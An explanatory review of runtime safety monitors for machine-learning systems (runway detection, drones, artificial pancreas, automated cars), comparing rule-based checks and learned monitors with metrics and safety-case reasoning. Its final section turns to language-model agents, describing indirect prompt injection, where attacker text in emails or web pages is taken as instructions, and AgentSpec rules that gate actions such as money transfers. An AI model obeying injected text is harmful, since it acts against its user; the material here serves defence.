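The scores come from Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*. They start from two quantities for each input x. The *safety return* R^S(x) adds up how safe the system is in everything that follows the model's answer, and the *mission return* R^M(x) adds up its progress with its task. With f for the model alone, (f, m) for the model with monitor m, f* for a perfect model and p(x) for the probability of x, the metrics are

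$$SG = \int p(x)\,\big[R^S_{(f,m)}(x) - R^S_f(x)\big]\,dx$$

$$RH = \int p(x)\,\big[R^S_{f^*}(x) - R^S_{(f,m)}(x)\big]\,dx$$

$$AC = \int p(x)\,\big[R^M_f(x) - R^M_{(f,m)}(x)\big]\,dx$$

*Safety gain* (SG) is the hazard that the monitor removes, *residual hazard* (RH) is the hazard that remains, and *availability cost* (AC) is the progress lost to the monitor's alarms. SG and RH add up to the hazard of the unmonitored model. SG can be negative, for example if a needless emergency stop causes a rear-end collision.

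Nobody can calculate these returns for every possible landing, so Dario and colleagues count images instead. They count an image as wrong if the detector misses the runway or draws a box that doesn't match it. For n images with right answers y_i, and m(x_i) = 1 for a rejection, the metrics become

$$SG = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \ne y_i,\; m(x_i) = 1\}$$

$$RH = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) \ne y_i,\; m(x_i) = 0\}$$

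$$AC = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i,\; m(x_i) = 1\}$$

A monitor that rejects 100 wrong and 50 right answers out of 1,000, and accepts another 100 wrong ones, has an SG of 0.10, an RH of 0.10 and an AC of 0.05.

### Results on ordinary images

Without a monitor, the detector was wrong on 20.2% of the test images. All figures in this table are percentages of the 2,212 images.

| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
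| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 |
| ODD check | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 |
| Input detector | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 |
| Model monitor | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 |
| ODD check and input detector | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 |
| ODD check and model monitor | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 |
| Input detector and model monitor | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 |

Dario and colleagues conclude that the monitors complement each other, because the gain from combining them is close to the sum of their separate gains. They also conclude that the loss of availability is still too great for safety-critical use.

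They do not compare the monitors with random rejection, but their figures are enough to do so. The share of images that a monitor rejects is SG + AC, the share of errors that it catches is SG divided by 20.2%, and the error rate among accepted images is RH divided by the share accepted. The following figures are calculated here from theirs and do not appear in their paper:

| Monitors | Images rejected | Errors caught | Accepted images still wrong |
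| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD check | 20.5% | 22.8% | 19.6% |
| Input detector | 19.1% | 20.3% | 19.9% |
| Model monitor | 10.6% | 19.8% | 18.1% |
| ODD check and input detector | 34.9% | 36.6% | 19.5% |
| ODD check and model monitor | 27.7% | 36.6% | 17.6% |
| Input detector and model monitor | 27.3% | 35.1% | 18.0% |
| All three | 40.8% | 48.0% | 17.7% |

A monitor that rejected 20.5% of the images at random would catch 20.5% of the errors on average. The ODD check caught 22.8%, or about 102 wrong images where chance would give 92. A difference of ten could easily be luck, especially since images of the same runway resemble each other. The input detector did no better, catching about 91 wrong images where chance would give 85. Only the model monitor clearly beat chance, catching about 88 when the expected number was 47.

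With all three monitors, the system rejects two images in five and still gives wrong answers for 17.7% of those it accepts. Correct answers that the system can use fall from 79.8% to 48.7% of all images. Without the input detector, the error rate among accepted images is practically the same (17.6%), and availability falls by almost 11 points less.

The evidence that the monitors complement each other is also weaker than it looks. Three monitors that rejected images at random, at the same rates, would together reject about 42.5% of the images and catch the same share of the errors, which isn't far below the sum of their separate shares (50.2%). Gains that nearly add up show that the monitors reject different images, but not that each monitor recognises a different kind of failure.

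The ODD check did poorly because the network was almost as accurate outside the approach cone (77.6% of images correct) as inside it (80.4%). The check's purpose is to keep the system where its developers have evidence of its accuracy. By that standard, rejecting a correct answer outside the ODD is no loss. This is a good reason to have an ODD check, but it doesn't make the accepted answers more accurate.

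The model monitor may have had a disadvantage that the totals hide. It examines the values behind predicted boxes, so if the network draws no box, it presumably has nothing to examine. The detector's precision of 0.869 and recall of 0.781 imply about 1,990 boxes for 2,212 images, so at least 220 images had no box at all. That is about half of all the errors. (The published figures don't quite agree, since with one runway per image a recall of 0.781 means that at least 21.9% of images are wrong, rather than 20.2%.)

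For runway landing, missing boxes may also be less dangerous than misplaced ones. A landing system that expects one runway can treat the absence of a box as an alarm, whereas a misplaced box could mislead it. For a drone looking for people on a landing site, the missing box would be the dangerous error. The metrics count both errors equally. Guerin and colleagues warn that such evaluation choices are safety assumptions, which researchers rarely state.

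### Results on corrupted images

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues degraded all 2,212 images in five ways, each at three strengths. The five were increased brightness, out-of-focus blur, frosted-glass blur, fog, and Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel at random. They left the recorded positions and attitudes unchanged, so the ODD check could not detect any of these changes. This is realistic for blur and noise, but the written ODD excludes fog, and an aircraft with visibility data, which LARD lacks, could check for it.

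The table gives a selection of their results, converted in the same way as before:

| Images | Wrong without a monitor | Input detector rejects | Input detector catches | Model monitor rejects | Model monitor catches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrupted | 20% | 19% | 20% | 11% | 20% |
| Light fog | 24% | 40% | 37% | 13% | 21% |
| Heavy fog | 29% | 95% | 96% | 17% | 27% |
| Medium frosted blur | 39% | 19% | 16% | 17% | 16% |
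| Medium defocus blur | 42% | 100% | 100% | 21% | 22% |
| Strong brightening | 61% | 100% | 100% | 30% | 34% |
| Heavy Gaussian noise | 82% | 100% | 100% | 13% | 6% |

"Catches" again means the share of the network's errors that an approach rejects. The input detector rejected almost every image with Gaussian noise, even at the lowest strength, where the network was still right on 68% of the images. Under medium frosted blur, it rejected 19% of images, the same as with no corruption, and missed 84% of the errors. Frosted blur evidently leaves the four image properties almost unchanged until it becomes strong.

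In all 15 corrupted sets, the share of errors the input detector caught was within five percentage points of the share of images it rejected. The detector can often distinguish corrupted images from clean ones, but within either group it can't distinguish the network's errors from its correct answers. Its usefulness therefore depends on how common corruption is. If half of all images had heavy Gaussian noise and the rest were clean, it would catch 84% of the errors by rejecting 60% of the images. If only one image in a hundred had such noise, it would catch 23% of the errors by rejecting 20% of the images, which is close to what random rejection would achieve.

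Dario and colleagues consider the high rejection rates acceptable because such corruptions are rare. That is reasonable for a broken camera but less convincing for fog. The heaviest fog raised the network's error rate by only nine percentage points, yet the detector rejected 94% of the correct answers.

The model monitor caught 6% to 34% of the errors, depending on the corruption. Under heavy noise it was worse than random, as the network was wrong on 36% of the images the monitor rejected and 89% of those it accepted. This is probably because the network drew no box on most noisy images, which left the monitor with nothing to reject. Dario and colleagues instead point out that whatever disturbs the network also disturbs a monitor that reads its internal values. They recommend filtering out corrupted images first and using the model monitor on the rest. This works for noise, but not for medium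 frosted blur, where the two monitors together still missed 71% of the errors.

### Limits of the comparison

These results come from one detector and one dataset, and Guerin and colleagues stress that a monitor's scores apply only to the model and domain on which they were measured. Training and test images both came from Google Earth, so the experiment did not test a change of image source, which can badly affect a runway detector. Repeating the experiment on the newer LARD 2.0 dataset would also test a different ODD check, because Bougacha and colleagues tightened the approach cone, divided it into segments and added airports with several runways.

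The monitors are simple. Dario and colleagues chose four whole-image properties to illustrate the principle of an input detector, and a detector that used feature vectors might have recognised frosted blur. The model monitor of Valentin and colleagues is more elaborate, but they tested it on artificial crops, so its score can't be compared with these. Dario and colleagues also report each monitor at a single setting. Their model monitor rejected half as many images as the ODD check, and it is unknown how many errors it would have caught at the same rejection rate.

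The overlap threshold of 0.7 is strict for distant runways. If a predicted box has the right size but lies d pixels to one side of a runway w pixels wide, the overlap is

$$\frac{w-d}{w+d}$$

If the box for a runway 10 pixels wide is shifted by two pixels, the overlap score is 0.67 and the prediction counts as an error. The box for a runway 100 pixels wide can be off by 17 pixels before it counts as one. At the more usual threshold of 0.5, the small box could be three pixels off. Some of the 20.2% are therefore probably near misses, which are hard to detect from an image property or an internal value. A looser threshold would lower the error rate and might change the ranking of the monitors.

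### Why the drone test favoured the ODD check

The drone test gave a much better impression of ODD checks, with the network's recall at 0.87 inside the ODD against 0.51 over all flights. The results don't contradict each other. Let q be the share of images outside the ODD, and e_out and e_in the error rates outside and inside. An ODD check that rejects exactly the outside images then has this advantage over random rejection of the same number:

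$$SG - q\,e = q\,(1-q)\,(e_{\text{out}} - e_{\text{in}})$$

where e is the overall error rate. On the runway images, q was 20.5% and the error rates were 22.4% and 19.6%, so the advantage was about half a percentage point. If the network had failed on 80% of the images outside the cone, it would have been almost ten points.

Torens and colleagues made both factors large by far exceeding the limits on half their flights, whereas the runway images outside the cone still show a runway from an approaching aircraft. The drone test also did not count correct answers lost outside the ODD, so it has no figure to compare with the 15.9-point loss of availability.

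An ODD check is most useful where the network's accuracy drops sharply at a limit that the system often crosses. Engineers can measure the drop in advance by testing the network on both sides of each limit.

### Rules and learned monitors in other comparisons

Few other studies run rules and learned monitors on the same data. *Monitoring of Perception Systems* (2022) describes one that ran Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in a simulator. The researchers wrote 18 tests that compare the obstacles reported by the camera, the radar, the laser scanner and the software that merges their data. One test fails if two sources report different numbers of obstacles in the area both cover. Another fails if their positions for the same obstacle differ by more than 2.5 metres.

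A simple rule that raises an alarm if any test fails detected faults with 89.1% accuracy. The best of four graph neural networks, which learned from examples how to interpret the test results, reached 83.9%. When tests across two successive moments were added, the best rule-based method reached 93.3% and the best network 83.1%. But the learned methods received only the results of the hand-written tests, so these figures compare two ways of interpreting those results. Learning helped more with the harder task of identifying which part had failed. A probabilistic model with parameters fitted to data did this with 93.3% accuracy, against 91.1% for the rule-based method.

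In another scenario, a deer crossed the road in front of the car. The radar detected it and the camera did not, so a test failed and the monitor raised an alarm 7.2 seconds before the collision. The car needed only 1.4 seconds to stop. Then the deer left the radar's field of view. The camera and laser scanner both missed it, so their reports agreed and the alarm stopped until the radar detected the deer again.

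*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (2021) has a more direct comparison. An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic patient's blood glucose and controls an insulin pump. The researchers injected faults into the control software in 8,820 simulations on each of two patient simulators. Their monitor has 12 rules about the pump's commands. According to one of them, if glucose is below its target and falling, while the insulin active in the body is rising and above a limit β, the pump must not increase the dose. The table compares the monitors by F1, which combines precision and recall:

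| Monitor | First simulator | Second simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| General medical limits on glucose | 0.73 | 0.41 |
| The 12 rules, limits not fitted to data | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Best learned monitor, a neural network for time series | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| The 12 rules, limits fitted to data | 0.97 | 0.98 |

The general limits resemble an ODD check because they mostly test whether a value is in a normal range, regardless of what the pump is doing. On the second simulator, they raised an alarm in nearly every safe situation. The neural network did better than the rules until the researchers fitted the rules' limits to data. When a monitor could also correct the pump's commands, the fitted rules prevented 54% of the hazards and caused 8 new ones. A learned decision tree prevented 40% and caused 227 new ones, because its false alarms led to needless corrections.

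The researchers built the baselines themselves, which usually favours the method being tested. The fitted limits also didn't transfer well between patients. With limits learned from other people's data, the monitor missed between 21% and 28% of the hazards for the three patients whose results they list. None of the faults affected the glucose sensor, and false readings from it would give both the controller and the monitor wrong input.

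Two studies of object detectors suggest that rules and learned monitors find different errors. *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models* (2020) used hand-written consistency rules to find wrong boxes with confidence as high as the 94th percentile, which a monitor based on low confidence would accept. *Finding Label and Model Errors in Perception Data With Learned Observation Assertions* (2022) describes a tool that learns what normal objects and tracks look like. The study removed every error that hand-written rules had found, then used the tool to rank the remaining predictions by how suspicious they were. Of the tool's top ten, 82% were real errors, compared with 42% when predictions of borderline confidence were selected instead. This is better evidence that the two methods complement each other than the sums in the runway experiment, because the learned tool had to find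 errors the rules had missed. However, both tools can search recorded data, where a person has time to check each finding.

### Failure classes and mechanisms

The table extends the runway comparison to all the failure classes and adds the proof-based check on actions, which the experiment did not include. "Caught" means that the mechanism raises an alarm or blocks the dangerous action. "Conditional" means that whether it does so depends on the factor given. Conditions outside the ODD have two rows because the result depends on whether an instrument measures them. Percentages are from the runway experiment.

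| Failure class | ODD check | Proof-based action check | Input detector | Model monitor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Measured condition outside the ODD (8 degrees off the centreline) | Caught: the reading exceeds a limit | Conditional: the proof's assumptions must still hold | Conditional: the image must look unusual | Conditional: the network's internal values must change |
| Unmeasured condition outside the ODD (fog, without weather data) | Missed: there is no reading to check | Conditional: another sensor must locate the hazard | Conditional: it rejected 95% of images in heavy fog, 40% in light fog | Conditional: it caught 27% of errors in heavy fog |
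| Changed appearance inside the ODD (low sun) | Missed: every value is in range | Conditional: another sensor must locate the hazard | Conditional: the change must affect a property it measures | Conditional: it caught 34% of errors under strong brightening |
| Unfamiliar content inside the ODD (a drag-racing strip) | Missed: no rule mentions it | Conditional: another sensor must locate the hazard | Conditional: its features must describe content, not just brightness | Conditional: the network must not confuse it with something familiar |
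| In-distribution error (a box far too short) | Missed: conditions are normal | Conditional: it blocks a bad command but not a bad position estimate | Missed: the image is ordinary | Conditional: it caught a fifth of all errors on the uncorrupted images |
| Deliberately manipulated input (fake runway markings) | Missed: the aircraft's position is in range | Conditional: the attack must not reach the check's own sensors | Conditional: the change must be conspicuous | Conditional: an attacker can search for inputs that pass |
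| Sensor fault (camera noise, false position) | Conditional: it can notice a missing reading but not a plausible false one | Conditional: its own sensors must work | Conditional: it can notice a bad image but not a false position | Conditional: it caught only 6% of errors under heavy noise |
| Wrong or incomplete specification (parallel runways left out) | Missed: the check has the same gap | Missed: the proof has the same gap | Conditional: whatever is left out must look unusual | Conditional: the network may be sure of the wrong runway |

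## Combining rules with learned monitors in a safety case

No single mechanism catches every class of failure, so developers of a car or an aircraft usually need several. They also have to convince a regulator or their own safety engineers that the combination is good enough. They do this with a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular environment.

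### What a safety case has to show

*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) discusses a safety case for a car that parks itself. Its main requirement is that the car must not collide with a pedestrian while the car is moving. The argument for the pedestrian-detection network divides into smaller claims: the training data are appropriate, the network is well designed and trained, and tests confirm that it works. Each claim is ultimately supported by evidence, such as a measure of how many relevant scenarios the data cover.

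An ODD check needs three claims of this kind. For the landing drone's altitude limit of 50 metres, the first claim is that the program raises an alarm whenever the reading exceeds 50 metres, which engineers can prove. The second is that the reading is accurate, which they can support with ordinary instrument tests. The third is that the network works well enough below 50 metres. The evidence for this claim is statistical, and for the drone it is a recall of 0.87. Proving the program correct does not support the third claim, because a program can implement its specification perfectly even if the specification is wrong.

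A learned monitor usually has no specification to check it against. In *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, practitioners reported that they could not say how a network is likely to fail, because they could not analyse it part by part. They also found it hard to identify suitable conditions for a monitor to check. The safety case then has to rely on test results, which are evidence only for conditions like those tested.

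Strong statistical claims need a lot of data. If a monitor catches all of 3,000 independent errors, engineers can say with 95% confidence that it misses at most about one in 1,000. If the network makes one error per 1,000 images, collecting those errors takes about three million labelled images.

A safety case can also become outdated. Vardal and colleagues use monitors to detect changes in the system or environment that invalidate it. An alarm may then be a reason to re-examine the safety case as well as to discard the component's output.

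### Learning the ODD from simulation

For an ODD check, the weakest of the three claims is that the limits match what the network can handle. Torfah, Junges and colleagues (2021), in *Formal Analysis of AI-Based Autonomy*, derive the limits from simulated failures. They used TaxiNet, the network that estimates a taxiing aircraft's position relative to the centreline, and proceeded as follows:

1. They described the possible situations in a short program. The time is between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., it rains in a third of cases, and the aircraft starts up to 8 metres from the centreline.
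2. They ran 500 simulations with the network guiding the aircraft.
3. For each moment, they recorded the conditions and whether the aircraft stayed close enough to the centreline soon afterwards. The label covers ten time steps, starting after a gap of five to leave time for a response, and tolerates two violations.
4. An algorithm fitted a *decision tree*, a series of simple questions about the conditions, to predict the label.

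When the tree predicts a violation, a switch passes control to a safer controller, which in this case is a simple program that imitates a human. Torfah and colleagues weighted the errors so that the tree would miss fewer dangerous situations, even though it would raise more false alarms. They also advise against giving the monitor the camera image or the network's output, so that a bad image can't mislead both the monitor and the network.

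The first tree used weather, time of day and starting position. It raised alarms mainly on clear afternoons, when the aircraft's shadow caused errors in the network's output. Even with this monitor, the aircraft left the runway in many simulations near the 1,000-foot markers, where black skid marks covered the centreline. Torfah and colleagues then added skid marks to the tree's inputs. The new tree learned to raise an alarm after ten time steps on a long stretch of skid marks and to return control to the network afterwards.

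The algorithm can find limits, but a person still has to list the conditions it may use. The simulator also provides the exact position of the skid marks. A real aircraft would have to detect them, perhaps with the same camera, or use a map that goes out of date as landings leave new marks. The study shows example runs but gives no rates for missed violations or false alarms.

Torfah and colleagues also describe a loop that they did not use in this experiment. A program generates a monitor, the simulator searches for cases where the monitor misses a violation or raises a false alarm, and these *counterexamples* help correct the next version. This concentrates the simulations on cases where the monitor is wrong, which is useful because there are too many combinations of conditions to simulate them all. Even a coarse division of TaxiNet's conditions gives 6,144 combinations for a single moment.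 However, the loop can find only counterexamples that the simulator can produce.

Conditions can also determine which of several networks to use. In Luque-Cerpa, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Contextual Runtime Monitors for Safe AI-Based Autonomy*, a monitor chooses the controller with the lowest predicted risk and switches to a verified fallback if it trusts none of them. For controller c in conditions ξ, a list of numbers, the predicted probability of a violation is

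$$P(\text{violation} \mid c, \xi) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta_c^{\top}\xi}}$$

where the weights θ_c come from trial runs. Suppose one controller leaves its lane on 2% of dry trips and 30% of wet ones, and another on 8% and 10%. If half the trips are wet, the two fail on 16% and 9% of trips. Choosing the better one for the weather reduces this to 6%.

Luque-Cerpa and colleagues report significant improvements in two simulated driving scenarios over methods that ignore the conditions. But if time of day enters the formula as a single number, the predicted risk can only rise or only fall over the day. The formula could not then describe the steering network that He and colleagues tested, which was reliable only between about 9 a.m. and 1 p.m., unless engineers divided the day into categories.

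### Putting safety rules into a monitor's training

Engineers can also start from rules and use them to train a neural network. Zhou, Kouzel and Alemzadeh (2022), in *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems*, did this for a monitor that predicts whether an artificial pancreas is about to harm its patient. Training normally minimises a *loss*, a measure of how badly the network's predictions fit the data. They added a term for disagreement with a set of 12 rules:

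$$\text{loss} = \text{loss}_{\text{data}} + w\,|y - r|$$

Here y is the network's prediction, from 0 for safe to 1 for unsafe. The value of r is 1 if any rule classifies the pump's command as unsafe and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight given to the rules. When r is 1, a prediction of 0.2 adds 0.8w to the loss, and a prediction of 0.9 adds 0.1w.

They then disturbed the monitors' inputs with random noise and with a standard attack, which shifts every input slightly in the direction that most increases the loss. In one example, the attack changed the output of a network trained without the rules from "unsafe" with 93% confidence to "safe" with almost 100%. *Robustness error* is the share of predictions that change under such a disturbance. Training with the rules reduced it by up to 54.2% on average under attack and by up to 22.2% under noise. If an attack had previously changed 20% of predictions,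 a reduction of 54.2% would lower that to about 9%.

A stable prediction can still be wrong, and a monitor that always predicts "safe" has a robustness error of zero. The F1 scores on undisturbed data are therefore important too:

| Monitor | First simulator | Second simulator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules alone | 0.73 | 0.56 |
| Simple network, without and with rules | 0.89, 0.91 | 0.71, 0.82 |
| Network for time series, without and with rules | 0.93, 0.86 | 0.95, 0.90 |

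The rules helped the simple network but made the better network worse. However, Zhou and colleagues found that the time-series network trained with rules had the highest F1 under attack, so the benefit of the rules depends on how often disturbances happen. All these results come from simulated patients.

Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, describe this method alongside the alternative of keeping the rules as they are and fitting only their numerical limits. Engineers begin by listing accidents and hazards and choosing the variables that matter. They go through every combination of conditions and commands and turn the dangerous ones into formulas of the form

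$$\mathbf{G}\big(\varphi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \varphi_m \wedge u \;\Rightarrow\; \mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,H\big)$$

This means whenever the conditions φ hold and the controller issues command u, hazard H follows within time T. The data then determine the limits in each φ.

The second method is much easier to defend in a safety case because each formula traces back to a named hazard, and the program that runs in the pump evaluates the formula itself. In the first method, the rule in the loss only influences training, and nothing forces the finished network to obey it. The fitted rules from the group's 2021 study also had better F1 scores than its neural networks. Both methods still need working sensors, since Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues assume that other measures protect the readings.

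### Readable rules about driving conditions

A third hybrid learns its rules from the detector's mistakes. In Salvi, Trapp and Weiss (2025), in *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving*, each of 6,127 street images has a record of the conditions, such as weather, time of day and contrast, and of whether a detector missed an object. An algorithm groups similar conditions around typical examples and learns one rule for each group. With o for the current conditions, p_k for the typical example and σ_k for the group's spread, the degree to which o belongs to group k is

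$$\mu_k(o) = \frac{1}{1 + \lVert o - p_k\rVert^2/\sigma_k^2}$$

Membership is 1 at the example and 0.5 at a distance of σ_k. Researchers call the rules *fuzzy* because membership is a matter of degree.

The algorithm found ten groups and linked two of them to unreliable detection. One of these two consists of clear nights on city streets with certain values of brightness, contrast and clearness. Salvi and colleagues excluded both groups from an operational design domain (ODD) written in the style of ISO 34503. An engineer can read the exclusion, but it gives only single values, such as a brightness of 18.167. It doesn't specify how close to 18.167 an image's brightness must be for the exclusion to apply. Salvi and colleagues acknowledge that a single example may not represent its group well.

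They also built part of a safety case for a car that approaches a stopped vehicle. At 40 km/h with ten images per second, and with a stopped vehicle every 500 metres, the chance of meeting one is about 0.0022 per image. They multiplied this by a missed-detection rate of 0.23 and assumed that every miss causes a crash, which gives

$$0.23 \times 0.0022 \times 1 \approx 5.1 \times 10^{-4}$$

crashes per image, or about one every 2 kilometres. No regulator would accept that bound, but the assumption behind it is extremely pessimistic. In their scenario, the software that tracks objects loses the vehicle only after nine consecutive misses, and a crash takes five more. If misses in successive images were independent, the probability of 14 in a row would be about one in a billion. If a vehicle missed once stays missed, it is 23%. The safety case can't be useful without evidence about where between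 these extremes the detector lies.

In their abstract, Salvi and colleagues claim a greater increase in safety than other monitors achieve, but their results contradict this. Inside the ODD, the fuzzy monitor caught about 4% of the detector's errors by rejecting 3% of the images. A monitor that guessed at random caught about half of the errors but rejected 44% of the images. The fuzzy monitor caught none of the few misses that the researchers classified as hazardous. Its advantage is that it rarely rejects a correct answer. Salvi and colleagues attribute the low safety gain to the ODD, which had already removed the worst conditions. However, the detector still missed at least one object in about 40% of the remaining images, so the monitor had many errors left to catch.

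### From an ontology to a confidence score

The monitors described so far output either safe or unsafe. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance instead calculate how much confidence the safety case justifies under the current conditions. They start with a hazard, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an object, and use a *fault tree* to trace which combinations of events lead to it. They express the conditions behind these events as ODD attributes with numerical ranges, and use an ontology to record how the attributes, hazards and claims of the safety case are related.

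The fault tree then becomes a *Bayesian network*, a diagram of variables in which each has a table of probabilities that depend on the variables that influence it. The tables also cover how complete the training data are, how uncertain the detector is and how thorough the tests were. When the car observes new evidence e, such as rain, the program updates the probability of a claim q by Bayes' rule:

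$$P(q \mid e) = \frac{P(q, e)}{P(e)}$$

In a made-up example, the tables list the chance of adequate detection as 99% in dry weather and 90% in heavy rain. If the car estimates an 80% chance of heavy rain and a 20% chance of dry weather, its confidence in adequate detection is 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.99, or about 92%. This handles uncertain conditions better than a strict ODD limit, but the result depends on the table values, which experts supply at first and engineers can later refine with data. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance ran the method in a driving simulator but did not measure whether its confidence scores match the detector's actual success rate.

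Even the definitions involve choices. This ontology counts rain as heavy from 7.7 mm per hour, while the traffic ontology of Westhofen and colleagues starts at 10 mm, so only the first would count rain of 8 mm per hour as heavy.

Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance also refine the ODD's limits with decision trees fitted to simulations. Under two of the published rules, a car at the same high speed and in the same heavy rain is inside its ODD if visibility is 2,615 metres or less and outside it if visibility is better. This is probably an accident of the simulated data. An engineer can find and correct such an error by reading the rules, which would be much harder if a neural network had learned the same pattern.

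### The Connected Dependability Cage

The hybrids described so far merge rules and learning in one monitor. Aslam, Habib and colleagues (2026), in *Connected Dependability Cage*, keep them separate and assign each a different response. Their design for automated cars has four main parts:

- Several neural networks, which may use different sensors, detect objects at the same time.
- A *function monitor* compares their results within a zone around the car. A formula calculates the zone from speed, steering angle and braking distance. If the networks disagree by more than a fixed tolerance, the system excludes the inconsistent ones.
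- An *anomaly monitor*, itself a neural network, looks for objects or behaviour unlike the training data.
- If it finds any, the car switches to a simpler perception program without machine learning. This program groups laser-scanner points into clusters and classifies them by shape, with rectangles for vehicles and cylinders for pedestrians.

The car can also make an emergency stop or call a remote operator, and it records the sensor data after every alarm so that engineers can retrain the networks.

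Aslam and colleagues tested both monitors on a Volkswagen ID.3 in a car park in Clausthal-Zellerfeld, Germany. In the first scene, a box with a picture of a car on it stood in the ID.3's path. The camera network classified the box as a truck, but the laser-scanner network did not recognise a vehicle. When the box entered the zone, the function monitor raised an alarm and the ID.3 made an emergency stop.

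In the second scene, a person lay on the ground in front of the car. The anomaly monitor flagged the unusual posture and the car stopped. After the network was retrained on the recording, it recognised the person and the monitor no longer raised an alarm. This was the intended result, but the second trial used the same scene as the retraining, so it doesn't show how the system would respond to another person in another position.

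These are demonstrations with no error rates. The car had only two detection networks, so there was no majority when they disagreed, and stopping was the safe choice. With three networks, a majority vote could exclude the only one that had detected a pedestrian. Aslam and colleagues evaluated each monitor separately and did not test the switch to the simpler program. That program would be an important part of a safety case because engineers can verify its rules, but it could miss someone lying flat, who does not look much like a cylinder. It also uses the laser scanner, so a scanner fault would affect both the program and one of the networks.

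### When two checks miss the same errors

Combining checks helps only to the extent that they miss different errors. Suppose a network makes one error per 1,000 answers, and each of two checks misses half of its errors. With e for the network's error rate, m₁ and m₂ for the shares of errors that the checks miss, and ρ for the correlation between their misses, the rate of errors that pass both is

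$$e\left[m_1 m_2 + \rho\sqrt{m_1(1-m_1)\,m_2(1-m_2)}\right]$$

In a million answers, the network makes 1,000 errors:

| Relation between the misses | Errors that pass both checks | Rate per 10,000 answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each check catches what the other misses (ρ = −1) | 0 | 0 |
| Independent (ρ = 0) | 250 | 2.5 |
| Partly shared (ρ = 0.5) | 375 | 3.75 |
| Identical (ρ = 1) | 500 | 5 |

In the last row, the second check adds only false alarms. The relation between the two checks' misses matters even more when the checks are good. If each missed only 1% of errors, the rate would be one in ten million with independent misses and one in 100,000 with identical ones.

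An ODD check and a learned monitor can catch more errors together than they would if their detections were independent. Suppose a network makes 1,000 errors, half of them outside the ODD, and an ODD check catches all of those and none of the others. Adding a learned monitor that catches half of each kind leaves 250 errors. A monitor that catches only the 500 errors outside the ODD, perhaps because fog is easy to recognise, leaves 500, and one that catches only the 500 inside it leaves none. A developer who already has an ODD check should therefore choose the second monitor by its recall on errors inside the ODD rather than its overall recall. On the runway images, even three monitors together missed about half of the errors.

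Measuring the overlap directly is feasible in this example. Among 400 errors, both checks would miss about 100 if their misses were independent and 200 if they were identical, a difference that is easy to detect. Collecting 400 errors takes about 400,000 labelled answers. Measuring the overlap for very good checks would take far more answers, because errors that pass both would be rare.

Retraining a network can change its monitor's miss rate, as it did for the simulated cars that Terrosi and colleagues studied. For this reason, they call it an "illusory" solution to measure the network's error rate and the monitor's miss rate separately and multiply them. Multiplying the two rates requires much less testing than measuring the accident rate directly, but developers would need to test the monitor again after updating the network.

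### What authorities ask for

EASA's objectives for machine learning in aviation call for both ODD monitoring and OOD detection, so a developer who follows them can't choose between explicit limits and learned detectors. But using both doesn't show that they catch enough errors, or that they catch different ones, so the safety case still needs evidence of their combined performance.

The industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, EUROCAE's ED-324, is still a draft. SAE, the American engineering association, calls the same document ARP6983.

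Road vehicles have more published standards. ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, for example when a detector works as designed but fails to recognise a person lying on the road. ISO/PAS 8800 (December 2024) deals specifically with artificial intelligence in road vehicles. A PAS, or "publicly available specification", is a preliminary form of standard, and ISO 21448 was also a PAS before it became a full standard.

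According to Aslam and colleagues, the car industry still has no standard procedure for arguing that a perception network is safe, because ISO 21448 and the older ISO 26262, which covers malfunctions, both presuppose complete requirements. The monitors also need more research. Torfah and colleagues want a monitor to run on data available in operation, be right nearly all the time, and be more trustworthy than the system it protects. In 2021 they knew of no method that fully met these criteria, and they noted that the criteria can conflict, because a monitor with more inputs may be more accurate but is harder for people to check.

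## Permissions and learned classifiers for language-model agents

A large language model can also be a learned component of a bigger system. In a *language-model agent*, the model repeatedly chooses an action, such as searching a mailbox, running a program or paying a bill, and ordinary software carries it out. Each function the model can call is a *tool*. As with a runway detector, developers can restrict what the agent can reach or train another model to recognise trouble.

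The agent's environment is the set of files, accounts and networks it can reach, and designers control it far more exactly than weather or traffic. An agent on a computer with no network connection can't send an email, whatever text the model generates. Designers have less control over the content that tools return. In *indirect prompt injection*, an attacker places text in an email or a web page, and the model treats that text as an instruction.

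### AgentSpec, a rule language for actions

Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AgentSpec*, give the example of a user who asks an agent to transfer $100 to Bob. Bob is the user's son, but a colleague might have the same name. This rule covers the risk:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger Transfer
check !is_to_family_member
enforce user_inspection
end
```

It works as follows:

1. The model proposes a transfer, with a recipient and an amount.
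2. Before the software executes it, AgentSpec looks for rules with that action as their *trigger*.
3. It runs the *check*, a short function that tests whether the recipient is a family member. The exclamation mark means "not".
4. If the check is true, AgentSpec applies the *enforce* line and asks the user to confirm. A rule can also stop the agent, run a preset action or make the model reconsider.

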